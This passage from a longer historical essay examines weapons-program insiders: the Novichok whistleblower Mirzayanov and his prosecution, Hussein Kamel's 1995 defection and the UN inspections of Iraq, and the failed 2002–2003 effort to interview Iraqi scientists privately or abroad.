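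Wise gave most of the credit to Western pressure. The American government had protested repeatedly, including on the eve of President Bill Clinton's visit to Moscow in January. The American ambassador, Thomas Pickering, said publicly that it seemed strange to prosecute someone for telling the truth about an activity that broke a treaty obligation. Gale Colby, Irene Goldman and the human rights group Helsinki Watch campaigned for Mirzayanov's release. Joshua Lederberg, president of the New York Academy of Sciences, argued that if the Russian government did not drop the case, the world would have to conclude that Mirzayanov was right.

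These protests carried more weight because Russia wanted hundreds of millions of dollars from the West to destroy its old chemical stocks, and Waller urged Washington to make the aid depend on the chemists' safety. Still, Russian judges opened the January hearing and officers jailed Mirzayanov a second time after the American protests, so diplomatic pressure alone was slow to work. The second arrest gave campaigners a much better story because of the prison conditions and the visible conflict with a six-week-old constitution.

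Russian politics both helped and hindered the prosecution. The Security Ministry, which had started the case, could no longer defend it because a reorganisation had abolished the ministry and moved its investigators to the prosecutor's office. But nationalists had done well in the December elections, and Clarke thought Yeltsin preferred to accommodate the generals. Russia's Choice, the main bloc supporting Yeltsin, asked only for a quick and constitutional trial.

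Uglev may have helped too. He threatened to reveal the agent's formula at a press conference unless the authorities answered his complaints about unsafe weapons disposal by 4 February. Continuing the trial risked exposing the secret it was supposed to protect. The timing fits, but no official has said that the threat influenced the decision.

Mirzayanov then sued, and in June 1994 a Moscow district court ordered the prosecutor's office and the institute to pay him 30 million roubles, about $15,500. The Moscow Times' *Landmark Court Case Won by Mirzayanov* reported that he was thought to be the first citizen to win such a case against the prosecutor's office. The institute's representative told the court that its deputy director had asked the Security Ministry to consider charges because a still-secret instruction required him to. A month later the city court overturned the award, partly because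 the law did not provide compensation for emotional harm, according to The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*. The institute also sued Mirzayanov, Times Higher Education reported.

Mirzayanov's constitutional argument first gained judicial support in a later case. In 1996 the security service arrested Alexander Nikitin, a former submarine officer who had helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write about decaying nuclear submarines. The court that acquitted him found that Russia had no legal basis for classifying information as a state secret from 12 December 1993 to 6 October 1997, when parliament amended the secrecy law. Prosecutors called this finding groundless in an appeal that Bellona published, but Nikitin's acquittal became final in 2000. This reasoning would not have fully protected Mirzayanov, because he published before the constitution existed.

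### Twenty-eight years to change a list

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Convention but no Novichok agents. Leitenberg says that in 1994, within two years of the *Moscow News* article, Russia privately told the United States that it had developed them and described the work as legitimate. The treaty's other members received no such admission.

Mirzayanov moved to the United States in 1995. He had criticized the Convention, and American opponents of ratification often cited him, but he changed his mind. In a letter to Senator Richard Lugar, which the Federation of American Scientists published, he called the treaty the best way to deal with covert programs.

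In 2008 Mirzayanov published formulas for the agents in his autobiography, *State Secrets*. Publication was dangerous because the formulas might help a government or group make the agents. Without them, however, treaty members could not list the agents and inspectors' laboratories could not prepare to identify them. Mirzayanov had withheld the formulas in 1992. He believed this kept him within the law, but it left other governments with little they could act on.

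Western governments did not welcome Mirzayanov's book. In a 2009 cable, reprinted by the partisan blog Moon of Alabama (2018), the US government told its delegates to a meeting on chemical export controls to avoid substantive discussion of the book. If others raised the subject, the delegates were to "express a lack of familiarity with the issue" and suggest leaving it to experts in capitals. The instructions may have reflected a sensible fear of spreading the formulas, but they also helped Russia avoid questions.

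The scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, considered the Novichok agents in 2011. According to Kelle, published accounts gave inconsistent chemical structures, and the advisers had no data to confirm any of them. Utkin, a Russian chemical weapons expert, also objected that Mirzayanov, Uglev and a third chemist, Leonid Rink, contradicted one another. Such differences are common among insiders who worked in separate parts of a secret program, but they are also a fair reason for scientists to ask for samples, which only the Russian government could have supplied.

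On 27 September 2017 Russia announced that it had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. On 4 March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. Both survived. A second poisoning with the same agent, in nearby Amesbury that June, killed a British woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain blamed Russia, which denied any part in the attack. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical without calling it Novichok.

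The lists then changed within about two years. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made a formal proposal in October 2018, and Russia submitted its own the next month. After each side obstructed the other's text, treaty members adopted the Western proposal and a modified Russian one together in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020. SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats* records that they added two large families of Novichok agents and one individual agent, so any state with a facility making them must now declare it and accept inspection.

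Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. OPCW tests found a related agent that combined features of the newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed. Kelle sees this as a sign that lists can do little and wants members to reaffirm the treaty's general ban. Earlier listing would probably not have stopped a government willing to break that ban, but it would have given inspectors grounds to ask about the program and given hospitals and laboratories more time to prepare for the agents.

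### What a Russian insider could expect now

Mirzayanov is 91 and still lives in the United States. Uglev stayed in Russia, and after the Salisbury attack he gave interviews contradicting the government's denials. The independent Russian outlet The Insider reported in *Скончался изобретатель «Новичка» Владимир Углев* (2026) that he later advised it on its investigations of Russian intelligence agencies' use of Novichok. It also reported that he had spent his last years in the southern town of Anapa and died on 26 October 2026, aged 80.

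Van Brugen (2026), in *Novichok Inventor Mysteriously Dies After Infuriating Putin*, reported that leaflets accusing Uglev of paedophilia appeared on his door after his first interview in 2018, and that a caller told him he was a theft suspect. A car also hit him at a pedestrian crossing. He called the collision an accident, though he feared someone was targeting him. The Insider gave no cause of death, and nothing on record links his death to the state. The leaflets look like intimidation, but he went on talking to journalists for years and never returned to court.

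Uglev's experience is a poor guide to what would happen to someone with current secrets. His knowledge of the laboratory dated from 1990 or earlier, and he was well known abroad by the time he contradicted the Kremlin. Recent treason cases against specialists in hypersonic flight suggest that a working scientist could be charged with treason.

Between June 2022 and April 2023 the security service arrested three researchers from the Khristianovich Institute in Novosibirsk. Courts sentenced Anatoly Maslov to 14 years in May 2024, institute director Alexander Shiplyuk to 15 years that September, and Valery Zvegintsev to 12.5 years in 2025. All three trials were closed. In an open letter in May 2023, their colleagues wrote that the three faced prosecution for ordinary work such as giving conference talks and publishing articles, and that the institute had checked their material for secrets beforehand.

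The public cannot test that claim because the evidence is secret. If the colleagues are right, Mirzayanov's defence that he had disclosed nothing secret now fails even for scientists who had their work cleared in advance. None of the three had set out to expose a weapons program, and someone who did is unlikely to be treated more gently.

The law has also become harsher. Mirzayanov faced eight years in prison for disclosing secrets. Russian prosecutors can now treat many kinds of help to a foreign state or organisation as treason, which since April 2023 has carried a maximum sentence of life. Elderly or ill defendants may die before a verdict. Dmitry Kolker, a laser physicist from Novosibirsk with advanced cancer, died in July 2022, two days after officers took him from a clinic to a Moscow prison on a treason charge.

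The people and pressures that helped Mirzayanov are mostly gone. The United States spent about $1.2 billion destroying Russian chemical weapons, but Vladimir Putin announced in 2012 that Russia would leave the program that funded this work. Reformers in parliament can no longer win a prisoner's release from Lefortovo. The Moscow Times, which reported on Mirzayanov's lawsuit from inside Russia, says that prosecutors have since declared it an "undesirable" organisation, which makes its work a crime.

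Insiders still talk about Novichok. In May 2026 The Insider published what it called the confession of a woman who had worked in a laboratory that tested it. In the headline, she recalled being told that the staff were making antidotes. Mirzayanov signed his article and stayed in Moscow, but a Russian scientist who wants to reveal such work today would probably need anonymity or a home abroad.

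## Hussein Kamel and Iraq's weapons programs

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, oversaw Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 after a power struggle within the ruling family. Fearing what he would tell international inspectors, Iraq gave them more than half a million pages of hidden documents before they could question him. He told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 on a promise of pardon and died in a gun battle within days. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons that, as he had said, no longer existed.

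### A perpetrator who fled

*Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the 2004 report by Charles Duelfer's Iraq Survey Group, gives the fullest account of Kamel's career. The group searched Iraq for weapons after the invasion and questioned Saddam and his ministers. Kamel was the son of Saddam's cousin, and in 1983 he married Saddam's eldest daughter, Raghad. Saddam put him in charge of the Special Security Organization that year and of military industry in 1987. Kamel had no technical training, but he came to control the nuclear program, the production of nerve agents and the effort to extend the range of Soviet Scud missiles. By 1990 he was probably the second most powerful man in Iraq. His successor said that everyone in the military industries feared him.

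Kamel had also helped hide the programs. In 1991 he told Saddam's secretary that Iraq did not need to declare its biological weapons and that he would order the scientists to hide the evidence in their homes. Two scientists recalled a 1993 speech in which he told a large audience of weapons specialists that their work would resume and expand once the inspectors left. Dean Fischer, who interviewed him in Amman for TIME, wrote that Kamel indirectly admitted responsibility for the brutal repression of Shi'ites and Kurds after the 1991 Gulf War.

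Kamel told Fischer that he had acted in the country's interests. King Hussein of Jordan called the affair a family crisis, and *Regime Strategic Intent* gives most weight to Kamel's feud with Saddam's son Uday. Sanctions had brought Iraq close to bankruptcy, so Kamel may also have wanted to get out before a revolt overthrew the family. There is no sign that the weapons troubled his conscience, as Pasechnik said they had troubled his own. Although Kamel was a defector who knew an unusually wide range of his country's secrets, he can hardly be called a whistleblower.

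### What the inspectors had already found

After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), led by the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, handled the rest. The council would keep an embargo on Iraqi oil until Iraq complied. In a talk published by the University of Oxford (2023), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer said the council treated Iraq as a defeated state, so the inspectors could go everywhere and look at everything.

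Iraq at first declared only part of its chemical and missile programs and hid its nuclear and biological weapons work. When the inspections proved more thorough than Saddam had expected, he ordered Kamel in July 1991 to secretly destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. Iraq did not document the destruction, so it later had great difficulty proving what it had destroyed. Amir al-Sa'adi, a presidential adviser, thought the decision did Iraq as much harm as the invasion of Kuwait.

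By the summer of 1995, UNSCOM inspectors had found a great deal without a senior defector's help. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of 20 June reported the destruction of more than 480,000 litres of chemical agents and 28,000 chemical munitions. UNSCOM thought it had essentially finished accounting for the long-range missiles. The main gap was in its account of biological weapons. Iraq said it had only ever run a small defensive research program with a staff of ten. But UNSCOM had evidence that Iraq had obtained or tried to obtain everything it needed to produce biological weapons, and Iraq could not account for all of it.

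On 1 July, five weeks before Kamel left, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for an offensive program, but it still denied putting them into weapons. Inspectors had obtained this admission largely by using purchase records and information from foreign governments and suppliers. Iraq also hoped the admission would help end the embargo, since it had offered to address the biological question only if the prospects for lifting sanctions looked good.

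### Disclosure before testimony

Later that July Iraq threatened to end its cooperation unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August. On 4 August it gave Ekeus what it called a full, final and complete declaration on biological weapons, in which it repeated that it had never put the agents into weapons.

Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August with his brother, Saddam Kamel, their wives and their children. About thirty people accompanied him, according to Baram (1995), in *Turmoil in Iraq*, and the convoy of luxury cars cleared the Jordanian border in less than fifteen minutes. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of October sets out what Iraq did next:

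- On 13 August the oil minister, General Amer Rashid, invited Ekeus back to Baghdad. The government, he wrote, had discovered that Kamel had been hiding important information from the inspectors.
- On 14 August Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, withdrew the deadline.
- On 17 August Iraq told Ekeus to disregard the declaration it had made two weeks earlier. It admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.
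- On 20 August, as Ekeus was preparing to leave, Rashid asked him to stop at a farm that he said belonged to Kamel.

Ekeus had just complained in public that he had not received a single document. At the Haidar farm, his team found boxes of papers, microfiches, computer disks and videotapes in a locked chicken house. Most of the material concerned the nuclear program. Iraq had said it destroyed all such documents in 1991.

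The boxes had been in a safe house in Baghdad until Kamel fled. *Regime Strategic Intent* describes how Saddam's younger son, Qusay, then questioned the colonel who kept them. The colonel's former commander told him to move the documents out of the city and later to burn them. After nearly two days the colonel's men had burned about a quarter. Someone then had the idea of using the rest to incriminate Kamel, and a convoy took them to his farm by night. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as though someone had thrown dirt over them to suggest they had been there for years.

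All this happened before Ekeus questioned Kamel on 22 August. Baghdad could not know what Kamel would say, and since he had run nearly everything, it had to allow that he might reveal everything. By confessing first, it could take credit for cooperating and blame him for the earlier lies. The CIA reached a similar conclusion in *Misreading Intentions*, a 2006 review of its own mistakes. In a passage quoted by Time, the CIA judged that the Iraqis feared further revelations from Kamel and decided they could no longer keep up widespread deception under sanctions.

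Pasechnik's defection had no comparable effect on Moscow, which kept up its denials for more than two years. He had run only one institute, and his government faced neither foreign inspectors nor an oil embargo. Fear of a defector probably works best on a state that is already under inspection and has much to lose if another lie is exposed.

Even then, Iraq did not reveal everything. The farm documents did not include the headquarters files of Kamel's own organisation or the defence ministry's archives. In September Iraqi officials still insisted that their chemical weapons declaration was complete. They admitted to a much larger VX nerve agent program only after the inspectors confronted them with evidence from the farm.

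In December, UNSCOM wrote in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) that the disclosures had confirmed what it had long believed and saved it a great deal of time. This describes the biological program fairly but is too generous about missiles, which UNSCOM had considered nearly accounted for in June. By October it knew that Iraq had secretly built its own Scud-type engines, and it no longer had a firm basis for counting the missiles.

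### Three hours in Amman

Ekeus interviewed Kamel alongside Maurizio Zifferero, who led the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, and Nikita Smidovich, who led UNSCOM's missile team. They spoke to him for about three hours through an interpreter from the Jordanian royal court. Smidovich's notes survive as UNSCOM's *Note for the File*.

Zifferero asked first about the nuclear program. Kamel said Iraq had developed its uranium centrifuges at Rashdiyah, a site it had concealed by claiming the work took place at Tuwaitha. He said scientists had studied bomb designs weighing twelve, nine and then five tons, trying to make one that an aircraft or missile could carry, but had never come close to a test. Nuclear work had stopped, he added, though the blueprints survived on microfiche.

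Kamel also denied that Iraq had begun a crash program after August 1990 to make a bomb from its French and Russian reactor fuel, although the Iraqi government had told the IAEA about that program. He had been in charge of the nuclear effort at the time, so he may have been playing down his own part in it. He was more helpful about a faxed letter that Zifferero showed him, which purported to be a report to Kamel from inside the program. Kamel called it a forgery and pointed out mistakes in it. Zifferero had already concluded it was fake.

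Kamel said that Iraq's biological weapons work had concentrated on anthrax and that Iraq had put agents into bombs and a very few missile warheads. Ekeus suggested there had been 25 warheads, and Kamel agreed, but this added little because Iraq had given Ekeus the same number five days earlier.

Smidovich then asked whether Iraq had destroyed the weapons and agents. "Nothing remained," Kamel replied. He was vague about the timing, saying first that the destruction followed the inspectors' early visits, then that it came before them, and finally that it took place in the month they arrived. When Smidovich objected that UNSCOM had found no traces of it, Kamel said the inspectors had found where Iraq buried the remains.

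He later made the statement that became famous in 2003: "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said he had personally ordered the destruction of the chemical weapons. He also said that Iraq had ended its VX program after the war with Iran ended in 1988, and that he could not recall any return to chemical weapons production before the Gulf War, except perhaps on a minimal scale. But UNSCOM concluded from the new evidence that the VX program had continued without interruption until December 1990 and had reached industrial scale.

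Kamel said that Iraq had no long-range missiles left but had kept the blueprints and production moulds. He added that Saddam's Special Guards were hiding two Russian launchers in the same place as computer disks with nuclear information. When Smidovich asked why Iraq would keep launchers without missiles, Kamel answered, "It is the first step to return to production."

*Regime Strategic Intent*, which could draw on captured officials and free access to the country, supports both parts of his account. Saddam had ordered the secret destruction in 1991, and several of his senior officials believed he meant to resume the programs once sanctions ended. Kamel was much less honest about himself. He told the inspectors it was a joke to hold him responsible for the concealment, though he and Qusay had directed it. He was right, however, to dismiss as a joke the claim that the documents had been hidden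 at his farm.

### The pardon and the killing

Kamel told Ekeus that he would now work openly against the regime, but The Gazette reported that Jordan, other Arab countries, the United States and the Iraqi opposition all shunned him. Opposition groups had reason to distrust him because he had helped crush the 1991 uprisings. Fischer reported that Kamel had met CIA officers, which Kamel denied, but there is no sign that the agency offered him lifelong resettlement like Chang's. He remained in neighbouring Jordan, where Saddam's family could still reach him.

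Asia Times (2003) wrote that Hussein Kamel gave in to pleas from his family and assurances from Baghdad, which reportedly included a pardon from Saddam. In February 1996 he and his brother took their wives and children back to Iraq, a decision as dangerous as the Iranian scientist Shahram Amiri's return home in 2010.

The authorities separated the brothers from their families and put them under house arrest. Within days Saddam's daughters divorced them. Ali Hasan al-Majid, a senior member of the clan, then arrived with other relatives to reclaim what they called tribal honour. *Regime Strategic Intent* reports that the shooting that followed killed both brothers, their father, their sister and her children.

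Accounts differ over who was responsible. Saddam said he would have prevented the attack if anyone had told him, because "when I pardon, I mean it", but he also endorsed the killings and said they had purified the family. Asia Times attributed the deaths to his secret services. Neither account includes an order from Saddam. But the state was holding the brothers under house arrest, and an armed party could hardly have reached them if the guards had wanted to stop it. The clan may well have done the shooting, but that does little to clear Saddam. Leaving the killing to relatives also allowed him to claim he had honored the pardon.

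The killers may have been avenging an insult to the family as much as the disclosure of secrets. Their motive would have mattered little to anyone else in the weapons programs who was thinking of leaving, because Kamel was killed despite being Saddam's son-in-law and having been pardoned, and relatives who had told the inspectors nothing died with him.

### How the evidence was misread

Kamel's statement that the weapons were gone received little attention in 1995. UNSCOM's October report said only that Ekeus had met him and obtained useful information. Newsweek later reported, according to Democracy Now!, that the inspectors had kept his revelations quiet to bluff Saddam into disclosing more. If so, the tactic was sensible, since Baghdad's fear of Kamel depended on not knowing what he had said. It also meant the public heard about the programs he had exposed but not his claim that Iraq had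 destroyed the weapons.

The bombs and warheads that Iraq admitted to in August 1995, after Kamel's defection, dated from before the Gulf War. The admissions showed how much Iraq had hidden, but not whether any of it still existed. Many people understood them differently. The journalist Robin Wright, for example, told PBS that only the defection made the world realise how much Saddam "really still had". The Iraqi government handed over crate-loads of secret documents to protect itself from Kamel, but even the media watchdog FAIR, a critic of the case for war, wrote that he had taken them with him when he left Iraq.

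On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had admitted producing VX only after Kamel's defection led inspectors to documents. He did not mention that Kamel had also said in an interview that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons. Newsweek reported this shortly before the invasion. A CIA spokesman called the report "incorrect, bogus, wrong, untrue", and most of the American press ignored it.

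Analysts had reasons to doubt Kamel. He had directed the concealment, his account of VX was wrong, and he could not say when the destruction had happened. He also could not have known what Iraq did after August 1995, including the years after the inspectors left in December 1998. But he wanted the regime to fall, and saying that it still had hidden weapons would have helped his cause. He had also volunteered that it was hiding launchers and blueprints, which makes it less likely that he was covering up for Saddam. His statement could not have settled the question in 2003, but it was strong enough evidence that analysts should have tested it seriously against the view that Iraq was still armed.

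SASS Institute's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) quotes the CIA's review, *Misreading Intentions*, as acknowledging that its analysts did not spend enough time on the possibility that Iraq had changed. The review found that Iraq's statements by the end of 1995 were "for the most part, accurate". Analysts had learned to expect Iraq to cheat and then retreat when caught. After the farm documents, they could treat each new admission as further evidence of a cover-up.

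The inspectors distrusted Iraq because it had lied to them, including about what it had destroyed. Iraq had told UNSCOM that it destroyed 89 long-range missiles in 1991, when the true number was 83. It inflated the figure to hide that it was building its own engines. Inspectors who had caught this lie could reasonably ask whether Iraq had also lied about destroying its anthrax, and Iraq had few records to show that it hadn't.

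Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes how both further admissions and continued denial made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions on Iraq. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, found that Iraqi leaders tried to admit only what they thought their opponents already knew. This limited the damage from each disclosure, but it meant Iraq never got credit for volunteering anything. The Iraqi nuclear scientist Jafar, quoted in the blog post *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*, recalled that "one cover-up led to another, and another".

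Braut-Hegghammer also argues that Saddam could not fully control his subordinates. In August 1995 he ordered full cooperation with the inspectors, but the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a notice for one of her seminars, says that officials kept acting as if they had something to hide. They had received contradictory signals. In 1996 the leadership made weapons scientists sign a promise to surrender any documents they had at home, and those who did not could face execution. But when inspectors found a paper on the use of chemical munitions at air force headquarters in July 1998, a court sentenced the brigadier who should have hidden it to five to ten years in prison. Saddam also ordered a committee to purge factories of records about the old programs. Officials who wanted to avoid punishment could not be sure whether to hand over a file or destroy it, and to outsiders both the purge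 and the hesitation looked like attempts to protect an active program.

Kamel's 1995 defection forced Iraq to reveal more of the truth about its weapons programs, but other governments' response gave it less reason to reveal the rest. According to *Misreading Intentions*, as quoted in LobeLog's *Declassified CIA Document says Reasons for Iraqi deception about WMDs were misread*, Iraq's revelations brought more scrutiny, and its frustrated leaders became more convinced that inspections would never end the sanctions. *Regime Strategic Intent* likewise found that Iraq learned to associate cooperation with longer sanctions and the threat of war.

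Some specialists believed that Iraq's weapons programs had ended. A former IAEA inspector, writing in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, recalled general agreement by 1998 that the programs were completely dead. His view fits the nuclear program best, but it overstates the consensus, since UNSCOM reported in January 1999 that it still could not verify Iraq's biological declaration as a whole.

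After the inspectors left, the CIA had little new information. A 2005 review on the CIA's website found that most of the evidence behind the prewar analysis predated late 1998 and that long-held, untested assumptions had strongly influenced the conclusions. Andy Makridis, who briefed President George W. Bush for the CIA before the war, told CBS News that American intelligence had never penetrated Saddam's inner circle. Kamel had belonged to that circle, but he died in 1996. When inspectors returned to Iraq in 2002, they needed other witnesses, and the Security Council gave them the right to interview Iraqi scientists abroad.

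## The attempt to interview Iraqi scientists abroad, 2002–2003

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which let inspectors question any Iraqi in private, inside or outside the country, and take interviewees' families abroad with them. Few if any inspectors have had stronger powers to protect insiders from their own government. Inspections resumed on 27 November and ended on 18 March 2003, the day before the invasion began. In that time the main inspectorate asked 54 people for private interviews, held 14, and took nobody abroad.

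### What Resolution 1441 allowed

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, had replaced UNSCOM and dealt with chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. The IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, dealt with nuclear weapons. Paragraph 5 of UN Security Council Resolution 1441 required Iraq to give both bodies immediate and private access to anyone they wanted to interview, in the "mode or location" of their choice. The two bodies could keep Iraqi officials out of the room and help interviewees and their families leave Iraq.

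Interviews had been useful in the 1990s. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry (2010), the official British investigation of the war, that a cautious conversation with a nuclear scientist had often helped. The Inquiry's report quotes January 2003 advice from John Scarlett, a senior British intelligence official, to David Manning, Prime Minister Tony Blair's foreign policy adviser. Scarlett wrote that UNSCOM had found interviews extremely important, above all on biological weapons, where it had little else to go on. But Iraqi officials had sat in on some of them, interrupted, and plainly intimidated the person answering. Blix (2003), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, called interviews under Saddam "always somewhat problematic", because people knew what the regime wanted them to say.

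The resolution took away the Iraqi government's legal right to refuse the interviews, but it did not compel scientists to take part. In December 2002 Blix told the Security Council that inspectors could not take anybody out of Iraq without that person's consent, and ElBaradei said in January that the IAEA had no authority to force people to give interviews. The decision therefore lay with each scientist, whom the government could intimidate much more easily than it could the Security Council.

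Inspectors had gained these powers after a war, and UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* later called the authority to go anywhere and inspect anything an unlikely model for future inspections.

### Witnesses and tape recorders

Inspectors first needed to know whom to interview. Iraq gave UNMOVIC about 400 names, although UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500 people in the old programs. Britain supplied a database of about 6,000 names, but the database had little information on who had done weapons work since 1991.

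On 20 January 2003 Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. A week later one man came to his appointment at a Baghdad hotel with an Iraqi official and would not talk without a witness. According to a joint statement with UNMOVIC published by the IAEA (2003), UNMOVIC had by then asked 16 people for private interviews and held none. The numbers then rose:

| By | People UNMOVIC had asked | Private interviews |
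|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 16 | 0 |
| Late February | 28 | 3 |
| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March | 54 | 14 |

The final count comes from Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

The timing suggests that the government was deciding who would talk. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records that Iraq itself announced, just before Blix arrived for talks in February, that the first three people had changed their minds and would talk. Seven more agreed in the week before he briefed the Security Council on 7 March.

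These interviews were also not entirely private. Dawn's *Scientist accepts private interview* (2003) reported that Amer al-Saadi, Saddam's science adviser, told a press conference about the first one while it was still going on. A source at the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors supplied the scientist's name, so anyone in Baghdad could know that this biologist was alone with foreigners, and he could not prove what he had told them.

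That helps explain why interviewees asked for a witness or a tape recorder. Blix thought they wanted to show the authorities that they had said nothing wrong. He assumed that the Iraqis had hidden a recorder in the hotel room anyway, but the security service would have that recording, and a scientist needed his own copy to defend himself.

UNMOVIC refused to let interviewees bring a witness or make a tape. The IAEA was more flexible, and Reuters reported in February that it had let five people tape their interviews. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the IAEA eventually interviewed 17 people, two of them alone and without a tape, and found most of the conversations a significant help. Blix said that the IAEA had "caved in". The IAEA's choice looks reasonable for technical questions, since inspectors can check an engineer's account of a machine against the machine, but a recorded interview is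 much less useful for finding out whether a secret site exists.

Reports of threats were common but hard to check. Colin Powell told the Security Council on 5 February that Saddam had made scientists sign documents acknowledging that divulging information was punishable by death, and that Iraq would treat anyone who agreed to an interview abroad as a spy. Much else in that speech proved wrong, so it is poor evidence on its own. Senator Patrick Leahy said more cautiously, in the Congressional Record's *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003), that many people had suggested the scientists feared execution. Even without a new threat, Hussein Kamel's killing had shown them what could happen to someone who talked, and to his relatives.

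### Pressure to take scientists abroad

American officials pressed Blix hard to use his power to take people out of Iraq. He told the Iraq Inquiry that Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, considered this perfectly normal and believed that scientists would tell the truth once they were abroad. Blair felt strongly about it too.

Blix thought the idea naive. He asked the Americans whether scientists would reveal anything that put their relatives at home in danger. They replied that the families could come along, up to a dozen people. Blix thought a big Iraqi family might have many more. He also suspected that Washington was hoping for defectors.

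Blix's objection about families is strong. A dozen places might cover a couple, their children and their parents, but the state could still punish a brother or a cousin. Yet the alternative, an interview in a Baghdad hotel room that Blix assumed the Iraqis had bugged, offered almost no protection.

Iraq's position shifted in early 2003. In January, *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003), citing the Washington Post, reported that Iraq would not let its scientists go abroad for interviews. In February, Iraqi officials assured Blix that they would encourage people to accept interviews "in or out of Iraq". Blix told the Security Council on 7 March that he would request interviews abroad shortly, and the IAEA settled the practical arrangements for its own interviews. The inspectors left Iraq before either Blix's team or the IAEA had interviewed anyone abroad.

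Blix expected that if inspections had continued, he would have given in to the pressure and asked the Iraqi government to order scientists to travel. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier insistence on consent, but an order might have protected people better than an invitation. A scientist who leaves under orders has not volunteered, so the trip itself doesn't suggest disloyalty. Summoning dozens of people, including many with little to tell, would have protected them further. The protection would have weakened when they came home and security officers asked each of them what they had said. Plans to interview AI researchers under an international agreement would face the same problem.

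### A bill to let the scientists stay

Inspectors could help a scientist leave Iraq but could not offer a permanent home. Senator Joseph Biden introduced a bill in 2002 to let weapons scientists settle in the United States. The Senate passed it, but the House of Representatives did not act on it. Biden tried again on 23 January 2003, introducing the *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (U.S. Congress, 2003) with Arlen Specter and three other senators.

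The new bill would have admitted up to 500 scientists, engineers and technicians. Their relatives would not have counted towards the limit, whereas relatives do count towards the CIA's cap of 100 people a year. Officials could have admitted spouses, parents, children, married or not, and any other relative they approved. On paper, this met Blix's objection about large families better than the offer of a dozen places had.

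Applicants had to have "critical and reliable information" about an Iraqi weapons program, be willing to give it to the American government, and be in danger for doing so. After arriving, they had to disclose everything they knew and report on their whereabouts and activities. They also had to give up most of their rights to contest deportation until they received permanent residence. The attorney general would decide who qualified, and no court could review the decision.

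A scientist in Baghdad would therefore have had to trust officials of a country that was preparing to invade. The bill required cooperation with the United States but only a possible willingness to talk to UN inspectors, so it looked more like a program for defectors than a channel to the UN. *US hopes to lure Iraqi scientists* (Agres, 2003) described the bill's purpose as enticing them to defect.

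Interviewing scientists abroad might also have distorted what they said. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that defectors who want a reward tend to say what they think their questioners want to hear. American officials were sure that the weapons existed, so a scientist who truthfully said they were gone would have had more trouble persuading them that the information was critical and reliable than one who invented a hidden factory.

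The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2003, two days after the inspectors left. The House sent it to its Judiciary Committee on 24 March, according to a later U.S. Congress print, and it never became law.

### The centrifuge in the garden

Mahdi Obeidi led Iraq's effort to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, before the Gulf War. Afterwards, on his superiors' orders, he buried centrifuge parts and documents in the garden of his Baghdad house, where they stayed through both rounds of inspections. He came forward only in mid-2003, after Saddam had fallen, approaching the Americans with the help of the analyst David Albright. American soldiers still briefly detained him, but the United States later resettled him and his family. He published a memoir, *The Bomb in My Garden*, written with Kurt Pitzer, in 2004.

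Obeidi is the best evidence that giving scientists a safe way out of Iraq could have produced information. He knew of a real violation, had physical proof, and spoke once the government that threatened him was gone. But he also said that Iraq had not restarted the centrifuge program. If he had dug up the parts in January 2003, governments that already believed the program was active would probably have taken them as confirmation, much as they had misread the documents from Kamel's farm.

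Acting on a tip from an intelligence agency, inspectors found about 3,000 pages of documents at another scientist's home that January. Many of the pages were about enriching uranium with lasers. Blix suspected that Iraq was hiding documents in private houses. According to the Iraq Inquiry, ElBaradei told the Security Council that these looked like one scientist's personal collection from 30 years of work.

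### What the silence could prove

In late January Blix told the Security Council that a long pattern of refusals would be hard to attribute to anything but intimidation. He was probably right, but intimidation would not have proved that Iraq had weapons to hide.

*Iraqi Scientists Deny Arms Efforts* (2003), also relaying the Washington Post, reported that American officials questioned Iraqi scientists again after the invasion, interviewing four senior scientists and more than a dozen junior ones. Some had been under arrest for months, some had made deals in return for information, and at least one had agreed to talk outside Iraq. All denied that Saddam had restarted the nuclear program. Although prisoners had a motive to deny it, those with deals had a motive to offer information, so their matching denials are much better evidence than a statement in a Baghdad hotel.

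Even if Iraq had disarmed, its scientists had good reason to refuse private interviews. If inspectors later found something embarrassing, the security service could blame any scientist who had spoken to them alone.

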